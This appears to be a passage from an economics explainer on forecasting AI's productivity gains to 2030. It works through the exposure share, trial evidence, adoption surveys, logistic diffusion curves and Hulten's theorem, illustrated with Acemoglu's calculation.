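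Actual use is far below what the ratings suggest is possible. In computer and mathematical occupations, the rated share is 94 percent and the observed share is 33 percent. In 2023, for example, the raters considered it fully feasible for AI to authorise drug refills and pass prescriptions to pharmacies. Massenkoff and McCrory agree, but they found no one using Claude for this. Laws, specialised software and the need for a human check can delay the use of AI for a task like this for years.

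Observed exposure therefore depends on adoption as well as capability. If a pharmacy chain connects an existing model to its prescription records, the measured share rises even though AI has not improved. A forecaster who makes a frozen-capability estimate by holding the affected share at 0.14 until 2030 assumes both that AI systems stop improving and that nobody finds new tasks for existing ones, so the estimate can easily be too low.

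The frozen-capability gain of about 0.5 percent in TFP, worked out earlier, assumes an affected share of 0.14. If existing models spread to all the tasks in the second row of the table, the affected share would be 0.31 and, with the other inputs unchanged, the gain would be 1.1 percent. But the adoption share has to refer to the same tasks as the affected share. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, in mid-2026 people used AI for 10 percent of the instances of tasks that make up 14 percent of work, or 1.4 percent of all work. The same amount of use is an adoption share of 4.5 percent when measured against 31 percent of work. An estimate that uses the wider affected share should start from this lower adoption share and let it grow.

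The 0.14 is also low for reasons unrelated to adoption. Massenkoff and McCrory designed it to track the risk that workers lose their jobs, so they gave assistance half weight. That is harder to defend in an estimate of productivity, because most trials already measure the gain from assistance, so halving the tasks discounts it again. Full weight would raise the figure to between 0.14 and 0.28, depending on how much of the use is assistance. Weighting by pay would also raise it, because the most exposed quarter of workers earn 47 percent more than those with no exposure.

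*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares the share of work AI can affect in Acemoglu's estimate with the share in an estimate Anthropic made from usage data in January 2026. Both come to between 18 and 20 percent of total wages. The match is partly luck, because Acemoglu's share describes what models could do in 2023, while Anthropic's describes what people did with them in 2025. Still, it makes 0.20 a reasonable figure for the share of work that AI already reaches. Anthropic does not apply a profitability filter like Acemoglu's 23 percent because it reasons that people who use Claude for a task have already decided it is worthwhile. Applying the 23 percent to observed use would discount for cost twice.

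### What trials find

Some trials report how much less time a task takes with AI, and others report how much more work people get done. Taking the natural logarithm of the speedup puts both results on the same scale. A gain of 0.30 means a task takes 26 percent less time, or equivalently that a worker completes 35 percent more tasks in an hour. A gain of 0.69 means a task takes half as long.

The best-known study outside software development covers customer support. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Alex Imas, 2026), a running review of the evidence, summarises it and about twenty others. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a large software firm as it gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more problems an hour. The least experienced agents improved by 30 to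 35 percent, while the most skilled barely gained and sometimes gave slightly worse answers.

Kevin Cui and colleagues ran randomised trials of an AI coding assistant with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used it completed 26 percent more tasks, measured in pull requests (batches of code changes that a developer submits for review). The share of software builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the additional work was trial and error. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites smaller effects from access alone, of 13 to 22 percent at Microsoft and 8 to 9 percent at Accenture. The effect of access is the wrong basis for the gain per task because it already includes people who never use the tool, so multiplying it by an adoption share would count non-users twice.

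METR's 2025 trial had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected to be 24 percent faster with it, and afterwards believed they had been 20 percent faster. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, but the trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them.

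METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the newcomers, but neither result is clearly different from zero. METR thinks both probably understate the time saved, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial in case they were assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say reliably how long each task took. METR no longer considers this kind of trial a reliable measure.

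*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), the largest study of 2026 agents, followed Microsoft engineers after the company offered them Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which can carry out a coding assignment with little supervision. Engineers chose whether to use the agents, and the study used the output of those who never tried either one to predict what early adopters would have produced without them. Adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5 to 33.7 percent), and the effect did not clearly fade over four months. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, they correctly found no effect.

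Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output from week to week. Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used agents on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50 percent more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. The cause could run the other way, since engineers may turn to agents in weeks when they have many small changes to make. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools.

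Microsoft's engineers already had AI autocomplete and chat, so the 24 percent increase comes on top of any gains from those tools. Compounding it with the 26 percent increase that Cui and colleagues found for the earlier assistant gives a combined increase of 56 percent, or 0.45 in natural logs. This is a generous estimate for software because the two studies covered different people and agents may replace some of the benefit of autocomplete.

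Results in other work vary much more. Imas describes a trial with 758 management consultants, in which those using GPT-4 finished 25 percent faster on tasks that suited it. On a task that did not suit it, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without AI. In Kenya, 640 small-business owners got access to an AI adviser for five months. Their revenue and profit did not change significantly on average, but owners who were already doing well gained about 15 percent, while those who were struggling lost 8 to 10 percent.

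These figures all measure time or output, but the gain per task is a fall in cost, so it should also include the cost of the AI. Suppose a $60 task takes 26 percent less time and uses $3 of computing. The cost falls to about $47, and the gain is 0.24 instead of 0.30. Computing costs much less than this for most office use, but heavy use of agents can cost much more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report that one Meta employee used an average of 281 billion tokens a month, which could have cost over $1.4 million.

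### From code to finished software

Speeding up one task does not speed up the whole job by the same amount. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when the tools were less common, and compared their output at successive stages of production.

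| Output of developers using autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent | Multiple of output without AI | Gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 2.85 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 1.03 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 0.26 |

The gain a forecaster takes from this table depends heavily on which output they count. Lines of code are a poor measure because AI can easily write long programs. Releases are closer to what customers pay for. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to human work that AI speeds up less, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. They also found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps had not. Either many of the additional apps are poor or users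 have not found them yet.

The gain in releases already includes the delay from these slower steps, so subtracting from 0.26 for bottlenecks within software development would count them twice. That subtraction is necessary if an estimate starts from the gain in commits or pull requests instead.

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the analytics company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers and found that they kept their individual gains through May 2026, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. Some of the time that AI saves the person writing code is therefore spent by whoever checks or repairs it, and a trial that times only the writer doesn't count that time.

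Software is also the field where AI has advanced furthest, and there is little evidence about how well it does complete pieces of work in other fields. Imas cites a comparison of 43 tests of AI agents with the US labour market. Management is 88 percent digital work but accounts for 1.4 percent of the test tasks, and legal work is 70 percent digital but accounts for 0.3 percent. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that AI can do a manager's or lawyer's whole job.

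*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* calls the drop in AI performance from benchmarks to real work a "messiness tax", and suggests that it may be a constant proportion. If so, real performance would grow as fast as benchmark scores, from a lower starting point. But OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI point to a growing gap, so a cautious estimate should not assume that the gain per task will rise in line with benchmark scores.

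### Why conversations with AI suggest larger savings

Anthropic's researchers Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory used conversations with Claude to estimate the gain per task at about 1.6 in natural log units, meaning a task takes a fifth of the usual time. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios at 0.30 to 0.45, about a quarter of that. Anthropic's January 2026 estimate is higher, at 2.2 to 2.5, meaning tasks went 9 to 12 times faster on average. Adhikari explains that, for each task, Claude estimates how long a professional would need without AI and how long the user spent with it.

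Both times are estimates, and Claude is assessing its own usefulness. An accurate estimate of the time spent in a conversation would still leave out what happens afterwards. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with AI, a gain of 1.6 in natural log units. If the user then spends 10 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the gain falls to 1.0. If one attempt in four also fails and the user has to do the whole task by hand, the average time rises to 37 minutes and the gain falls to about 0.5. This checking time and failure rate are illustrative but not extreme, and together they remove most of the difference from the trials. When Anthropic adjusted its estimate of US productivity growth for failed tasks and bottlenecks, it fell from 1.8 points a year to between 0.7 and 1.2.

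Selection explains some of the remaining difference, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, while a randomised trial includes tasks that suit it badly. The adoption share counts only the instances of a task that people do with AI, so the gain on those instances is the right one to use with it. But a forecaster who raises the adoption share from 10 to 40 percent should not keep the same gain. Most of the added instances are ones for which people had not found AI worth using before, and they will probably gain less unless the systems improve.

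People also choose different tasks when AI makes them quicker to do, so the time saved can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the value of what they produced as well as their speed, and gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand might have taken days, so AI appears to save a lot of time. But without AI the researcher would probably have made a simple chart, so the real benefit is only how much more useful the dashboard is than the chart. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own estimates from coding agents, which it treats as an upper bound on the time saved.

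*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*, which METR published in February 2026, tested the method on seven of METR's technical staff. An AI model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. Compared with the time the staff actually spent, these estimates implied that they completed the tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person. The author believes the true increase in productivity was much smaller. The wide range among seven colleagues using the same tool also suggests that an average from conversations depends heavily on who is using the AI.

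### Low, middle and high values

The following values are for 2030. The gain per task covers all affected work, not only software.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Gain per task | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The low value for the affected share is the exposure observed in late 2025. It is very likely too low, because it assumes no new uses for four years and counts assistance at half weight. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario uses 0.20, which is less extreme but still assumes little progress. The middle value follows the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, with half weight for tasks that need extra software. Those ratings describe the models of early 2023, so reaching 0.30 by 2030 mostly requires people to build and use software that is already possible. The high value counts all the tasks in those ratings. The actual share could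 be higher still, because cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of US workers and better models could affect more of their work.

The low value for the gain per task is close to the customer-support result. It suits a forecaster who doubts that the gains in software will carry over to other jobs, or who expects checking to take up much of the time saved. The middle value is halfway between customer support, at about 0.14, and the generous combined figure of 0.45 for software. It also matches Acemoglu's average from two early experiments, in which AI cut task time by about 27 percent. Newer models should do better than those in the experiments. Anthropic found that over seven months the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while the value of a typical task, judged by comparison with freelance job postings, rose by about 25 percent.

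The high value assumes that people finish affected tasks in half the time. Eloundou and colleagues' raters used this threshold, so the high value treats the savings they considered possible as typical in practice. Some evidence from heavy users supports this. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) calculates that their research output more than doubled as a result. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before and no wordier, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. The figures for lines of code and releases on GitHub also give reason to doubt it. The 1.6 from conversations is too high even for an optimistic case, unless the forecaster subtracts checking time and failures separately.

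Multiplying the two low values gives 0.021, half of the 0.042 that Korinek and colleagues' inputs imply for mid-2026, so it is hard to justify as a forecast for 2030. A cautious estimate can combine one low value with one middle value, which gives 0.042 or 0.045 depending on which input is low.

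## Setting the speed of adoption

The third input is the adoption share, the fraction of affected task instances that people do with AI. No survey measures it directly. Surveys mostly measure the share of firms or workers that use AI at all, and their results range from about 18 percent to almost 90 percent. A forecaster has to estimate a lower starting value from those figures and then choose how fast it rises.

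### Users, tasks and instances

Suppose a law firm has ten lawyers who each review the same number of contracts. Three of them use AI for one contract in four, and nobody at the firm uses it for anything else. The firm counts as an adopter in a survey of firms, and 30 percent of its lawyers count as users in a survey of workers. But only 7.5 percent of its contract reviews involve AI, and the share across all the firm's tasks is lower still.

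Survey figures for AI use also get smaller as the measure moves from workers to tasks to hours. The Real-Time Population Survey questions US adults aged 18 to 64 online every quarter. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* that 45.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they do, and which ones generative AI regularly helps with. On average, about 20 percent of the people who do a task use AI for it, and for 57 percent of tasks the share is below 20 percent. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that generative AI assisted 6.3 percent of work hours in the second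 quarter of 2026.

Official US figures on firms' AI use come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The survey asks about 15 functions (Grundy and Breaux, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), and 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer. Only about one business in ten responded, so these results could be wrong if AI users were unusually likely, or unlikely, to answer.

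Korinek and colleagues start from these figures for firms but set the adoption share for mid-2026 at only 0.10, because adopters use AI for few tasks and for only some instances of each. They give no formula for getting from 32 percent to 10, but moderate assumptions are enough. If 60 percent of the people with affected work at those firms use AI, and they use it for half of the instances, the adoption share is 0.32 × 0.6 × 0.5, or just under 0.10.

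The household survey suggests that 0.10 is low. The Korinek inputs imply that AI is used for 1.4 percent of all work, less than a quarter of the 6.3 percent of hours that workers report. The same workers say AI saved them another 2.2 percent of hours. Without AI, the assisted work would have taken 8.5 percent of hours, so AI saved 26 percent of that time. In natural logs that is 0.30, the middle value for the gain per task. The household survey therefore supports the usual assumption about how much AI helps, but implies that people use it several times as much as the Korinek inputs assume.

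Part of the gap comes from the cautious definition behind the affected share of 0.14. Part may come from workers overstating their use, as METR's developers overstated the time they saved. If the affected share is 0.31 instead, the household figure implies an adoption share of about 0.20, compared with 0.045 from the Korinek inputs. A conservative estimate can start from 0.045, although direct reports from workers imply a higher share.

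### Why the published figures disagree

The Census series is the best guide to how many US firms use AI, but comparisons over time need to account for changes in the question's wording. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and then it switched to "any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) calculates that the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 159 percent between the two versions. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes a second change in October 2026, when a presidential order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". While the wording was constant between those changes, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows use rising from 17.3 percent of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in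 early October 2026. The first two results under the newest wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a figure twice as high, with more than half of all businesses paying for AI in September 2026, but its data cover only customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that payment records also miss free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses. He raises a similar concern about McKinsey's survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI, because more than a third of them work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

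Firm size matters because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it from 18 to 32 percent. In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms employing 78 percent of workers use AI. Allen thinks firm size explains much of the difference between the two surveys, but most of it remains after weighting and must have other causes. Allen suggests several, including that Census respondents may report only substantial use and that executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

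The pattern is similar outside the United States. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of the firms use AI and more than two thirds of the executives regularly use it themselves, but the executives average only 1.5 hours of use a week, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

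| What the figure counts | Percent | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3 | Spring 2026 | FRED Blog |
| US workers who use generative AI for work daily | 12 | November 2025 | Allen |
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6 | Early October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same, firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7 | Average of six surveys to early October 2026 | Willison |
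| US workers who use generative AI for work | 45.2 | Spring 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI | 55.9 | September 2026 | Benaich |
| Firms using AI in four countries | 69 | Published early 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78 | November 2025 | Allen |

Only the first row is close to what an economic estimate needs. Using any other row as the adoption share in the basic calculation will overstate the effect of AI, perhaps eightfold for the last row.

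### The logistic curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly while few people know them, then quickly, then slowly again once only reluctant users remain. Economists usually describe this with a logistic curve:

d(t) = D ÷ (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

Here d is the adoption share, D is the ceiling it approaches, κ is the slope and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. When the ceiling is 1, the odds of AI use, d ÷ (1 − d), grow by the same factor every year, and κ is the logarithm of that factor.

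Korinek and colleagues use a ceiling of 1 and assume that the adoption share rises from 0.10 in mid-2026 to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 at the start of 2030. A share of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9, and a share of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times as high. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, and dividing it by the 3.5 years between the two dates gives a slope of 0.23 a year. The odds must grow sixfold for the share to reach 0.4 and 13.5-fold for it to reach 0.6.

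| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope per year | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Adoption share, start of 2028 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Start of 2029 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Start of 2030 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| End of 2030 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Years from 10 to 90 percent | 19 | 9 | 6 |

The last row follows from the slope, because going from 10 to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 81, and the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39. The row above it applies if "2030" means the end of the year rather than the start. On the fast path, the extra twelve months add 16 percentage points.

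Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, the odds that a US firm used AI grew at about 0.50 a year, the same slope as the middle path. But the share of workers who use generative AI and the share of work hours it assists have both grown at about 0.3 a year since late 2024. Bick and colleagues found that the average user's time with AI at work stayed flat, so most of the increase in hours came from new users. An adoption share that started at 0.10 and grew at 0.3 a year would reach about 0.24 at the start of 2030.

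The slow path is therefore a little slower than the recent growth in hours, which is about right for a conservative assumption. The public expects more adoption than this. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, and the median answer was that in 2030 people will use AI for 40 percent of the work it can do.

Firms' plans predict AI adoption over the next few months better than any adoption curve does. In the winter of 2025–26, about 22 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by July 2026 nearly that many were using it. Firms' plans at the start of 2025 were similarly accurate, according to Allen.

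### How fast earlier technologies spread

Korinek and colleagues note that technologies have historically spread much more slowly than language models have in recent years. They cite three classic studies, which together give a wide range of adoption speeds.

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of each US state's corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. In Iowa the share rose from 10 to 90 percent in about four years, faster than the fast path for AI. Alabama reached 10 percent about twelve years after Iowa did. Seed companies had to breed hybrids suited to each region, and they started where they expected to sell the most. Farmers also switched faster where hybrid seed raised profits more. Much of the national delay therefore came before farmers could buy suitable seed. Once they could, they were able to switch without changing much else about the farm.

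Electric motors took far longer to spread. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) starts from the opening of the first central power stations in the early 1880s. Electric motors provided only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories around 1900, and reached half by about 1920. That is a slope of roughly 0.15, or about 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one large motor brought little benefit, because the same shafts and belts carried power to every machine. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory around the flow of work, often in a new building.

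Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn compared 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This average is the least useful of the three for an estimate to 2030, because it measures how long a technology took to arrive in a country, and chatbots arrived almost everywhere within months.

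Plausible speeds for AI adoption lie between those of hybrid corn and electric motors. Corn spread faster because Iowa farmers could plant it without changing much else, while factory owners had to reorganize their factories to benefit from motors. A worker who asks a chatbot to redraft a letter also has little else to change. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to redesign its records, approvals and jobs, much as the factory owners had to reorganize their factories.

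### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect most of AI's economic impact to resemble the factory case. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that transformative effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lays out the argument, which divides progress into four stages:

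- Invention produces new methods, such as a way of training models.
- Innovation turns the methods into products for a particular use.
- Adoption is the choice by people, teams and firms to use those products.
- Diffusion, in their narrower sense of the word, is the change in processes, organisations, laws and norms that supports this use.

Each stage depends on the one before it, but the early stages also need lessons that come only from real use. AlphaZero, a chess program, became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo has spent about two decades developing self-driving cars, because it has to show that each version works on real roads. If most work resembles driving more than chess, each round of improvement can begin only after the previous one has reached users.

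Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why that wait is long. Benchmarks measure the parts of a job that are easiest to test, so a model that passes the bar exam may still be of limited use to a law firm. Much of what a firm knows about its own work is secret or has never been written down. Where mistakes are dangerous, people need a long record of safe use before they rely on a system. Some systems also do well in testing but fail in practice. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

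A common argument for fast adoption is that software needs little new equipment. Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher quoted in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here stands for "general-purpose technology"), expects generative AI to have its effects sooner than steam or electricity did because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Robin Hanson, the economist who writes the blog, answers that getting economic value from AI takes much more than easy access, and that many firms have found it hard. Easy access explains why 45 percent of workers already use AI, and the difficulty Hanson describes helps explain why it assists only 6 percent of their hours.

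Generative AI reached individuals quickly. About 40 percent of US adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people used AI so rarely in August 2024 that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. Their objection was fair when they made it, but it is weaker now because the figure for spring 2026 is 6.3 percent, although the survey changed its questions about time in between.

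A newer reply is that AI may do some of the integration work itself. Earlier technologies forced firms to reshape jobs around them, whereas a sufficiently capable agent could learn the existing job, connect old databases, convert records and write the missing software. Coding agents already do some of this. If the cost of integration falls with every new model, past technologies are a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI. Second Thoughts also suggests that nimble new firms could outcompete those slow to change.

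The disagreement is about how much of the delay comes from technical work and how much from people making decisions. Agents can shorten the technical work, but they can't negotiate with a union or persuade a regulator to accept a new procedure, and a hospital still has to decide who is responsible when the system is wrong. The case for slow adoption is weaker over ten years than over four. Over four years, it looks stronger for large organisations and regulated work than for individuals and small software firms.

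### What changes the slope and what changes the ceiling

In Bick and colleagues' model, a worker uses AI for a task if the gain outweighs the combined obstacles to adopting it. Some obstacles affect everyone who does the task, such as a ban on entering confidential data. Others are specific to the worker, such as a lack of skill, and the rest vary from case to case. Obstacles that workers and firms can overcome with time mostly lower the slope, while those that stay in place lower the ceiling.

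Regulation can do either. A slow approval process delays adoption, while a rule that only a licensed person may do something puts a ceiling on automation until somebody changes the rule. Liability has a similar effect even where AI is legal, because a firm that has to pay for mistakes will keep AI away from the instances where mistakes are expensive. Bick and colleagues compared actual use with the use they would expect from the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues:

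| Occupation or task | Actual use, percent | Expected use, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries | 17 | 61 |
| Bank tellers | 18 | 52 |
| Prescribing treatments or devices | 5 | 26 |
| Chief executives | 80 | 52 |
| Researching laws and precedents | 50 | 28 |

They suggest that privacy rules, compliance and liability hold back the first three, and that people with more freedom in their jobs face fewer barriers. This is an interpretation, since their data do not record why a given worker avoids AI. But it fits the overall pattern better than limits on AI's abilities do, because AI can handle much of a medical secretary's paperwork.

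AI often has to reach a threshold of reliability before it is worth using. Suppose AI saves $20 each time someone does a task, and an error that nobody notices costs $1,000. Using AI saves money only if it makes such errors less than 2 percent of the time. Reducing the error rate from 5 percent to 3 percent is not enough, but reducing it from 3 percent to 1 percent makes AI worth using for every instance of the task. Adoption can then jump, which a smooth curve does not capture.

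For most office work, the price of AI matters less than fixed costs, such as training staff, checking security and connecting the firm's data. A large firm can spread these costs over more workers, which may be one reason firms with at least 250 employees use AI at nearly twice the rate of those with fewer than ten. Individual workers also need time up front to learn what AI is good for. Bick and colleagues found that people who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Some of that difference is selection, since enthusiasts start early. However, workers whose other tasks are well suited to AI are also more likely to use it for a given task, which supports the idea that experience carries over from one task to another.

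Reorganising work lowers the slope more than anything else on this list, as it did with electric motors. Firms may become temporarily less productive while they reorganise. This should lower the ceiling only if competitors never force the slowest firms to change.

A lower ceiling matters most when adoption is fast. If AI can never reach more than half of the instances, the three slopes in the earlier table lead to adoption shares of 0.18, 0.30 and 0.39 at the start of 2030, instead of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. Lowering the ceiling therefore adds little caution to a forecast that already assumes slow adoption.

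### Adoption also depends on capability

In the model of Bick and colleagues, better AI automatically raises adoption, because a larger gain makes AI worth adopting for more people. A forecaster who raises the gain per task from 0.30 to 0.70 but keeps adoption on the slow path assumes that many workers will ignore a tool that halves the time their tasks take.

The Census figures show some sign of this dependence. A logistic curve has a constant slope, so a change in slope means that something else changed. Averaged over three surveys at a time, the slope was about 0.4 a year from late November 2025 to early May 2026, and about 0.6 from then until late September. The rapid improvement of AI agents in those months may be the reason. Falling prices or firms copying their competitors could have had the same effect, and less than a year of data is too little to tell these causes apart. The response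 was also small compared with the change in the technology. Time horizons on software tasks grew several times over during 2026, while the share of firms using AI rose by less than half.

Better systems can lower the adoption share at first, because they bring new tasks within reach that nobody is using AI for yet. If the affected share rose from 0.14 to 0.20 overnight and people's habits stayed the same, the adoption share would fall from 0.10 to 0.07. For this reason, the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which both shares reach 0.20 by 2030, is less conservative than it sounds. In that scenario, AI's share of all work almost triples, from 1.4 to 4 percent.

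The dependence is weaker in the other direction, because adoption of existing systems would continue even if AI stopped improving. The slow path to 0.20 therefore suits an estimate that assumes frozen capabilities well. A lower path, reaching 0.15 at the start of 2030, would have a slope of 0.13, slightly slower than the adoption of electric motors in American factories. That is a reasonable stress test but hard to defend as the main assumption, because the workers and firms surveyed so far have been adopting AI at least twice as fast.

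## From tasks to national output

A forecaster who has values for the affected share, the adoption share and the gain per task can estimate the effect on national output mostly by multiplying them together. Published estimates that use this method still differ about tenfold because their inputs differ. The method relies on a theorem that the American economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978.

### Hulten's theorem and the working formula

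According to Hulten's theorem, a small fall in the cost of producing something raises national productivity in proportion to how much is spent on that thing. Suppose that $3 of every $100 of national income pays for bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 10 percent cheaper. The economy can now produce the same output with 0.3 percent less labour and capital, so TFP rises by about 0.3 percent.

The hours bookkeepers save add about as much to national output as they cost, whichever industries employ the bookkeepers and however they use the time. In a competitive economy, labour and capital already work roughly where they are worth most, so an hour is worth about as much in its next-best use as in its present one.

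For AI, the relevant spending is the part of national income that pays for work done with AI. Wages make up labour's share of income, s_L. Affected tasks account for a fraction m of those wages, and people use AI for a fraction d of the instances. Multiplying by the gain per task, a, gives the working formula:

change in ln TFP ≈ s_L × m × d × a

With a labour share of 0.6 and the values from Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0072, or about 0.7 percent. In that scenario, work done with AI accounts for 2.4 percent of national income, and its cost falls by 26 percent.

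The formula gives the total gain once the inputs have reached their values, but the forecaster has to decide separately how long that takes. According to Cunningham's summary, an IMF estimate for Europe uses the same exposure, profitability and cost saving as Acemoglu but covers five years instead of ten, so the same total gain implies twice the annual rate.

The theorem holds only if prices are close to costs, because otherwise spending on a task is a poor measure of its contribution. It also requires that people whose time AI saves find other productive work. If they stay unemployed, the economy produces the same output from fewer hours, so TFP rises but GDP does not.

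For AI, the most important condition is that the change must be small. If a group of tasks makes up 10 percent of all costs and becomes 1 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1 percent however the economy responds. If those tasks become 99 percent cheaper, the formula gives a rise of 58 percent. But if every unit of output still needs the same amount of every task, productivity rises by only 11 percent, because total costs fall from 100 to 90.1.

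The formula goes wrong here because it holds the spending share constant. That is correct only if people buy enough more of a cheaper task to keep total spending on it the same. If they buy little more, its share shrinks and further savings apply to less and less of total spending. If they use it in place of other things, its share grows and the formula's estimate is too low.

The formula is more reliable for conservative estimates than for optimistic ones, because its error is small when the inputs are cautious. In the modest case above, the gain is 0.72 percent with constant spending shares and 0.63 percent with fixed quantities of every task. With the fast inputs (AI affects half of work, people use it for 60 percent of instances, and the gain per task is 0.80), the gain is 15.5 percent with constant shares and 11 percent with fixed quantities.

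### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu was the first to apply the theorem to generative AI in this way. He treats 20 percent of US work, weighted by pay, as exposed to AI, and assumes that using AI will be profitable for 23 percent of that work within ten years. That makes AI profitable for 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of all work. He uses the 23 percent as the adoption share, which assumes that by the tenth year AI is used wherever it is profitable and nowhere else.

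Acemoglu estimates the cost saving at 27 percent, the average of the gains in two experiments, 14 percent in customer support and 40 percent in professional writing. That saving applies only to labour, which makes up 57 percent of the cost of exposed work, so the total cost of an affected task falls by about 15.4 percent. Multiplying this by 4.6 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.71 percent over ten years, the figure in his April 2024 draft. The later version has 0.66 percent, which implies a saving of just over 14 percent on the same tasks.

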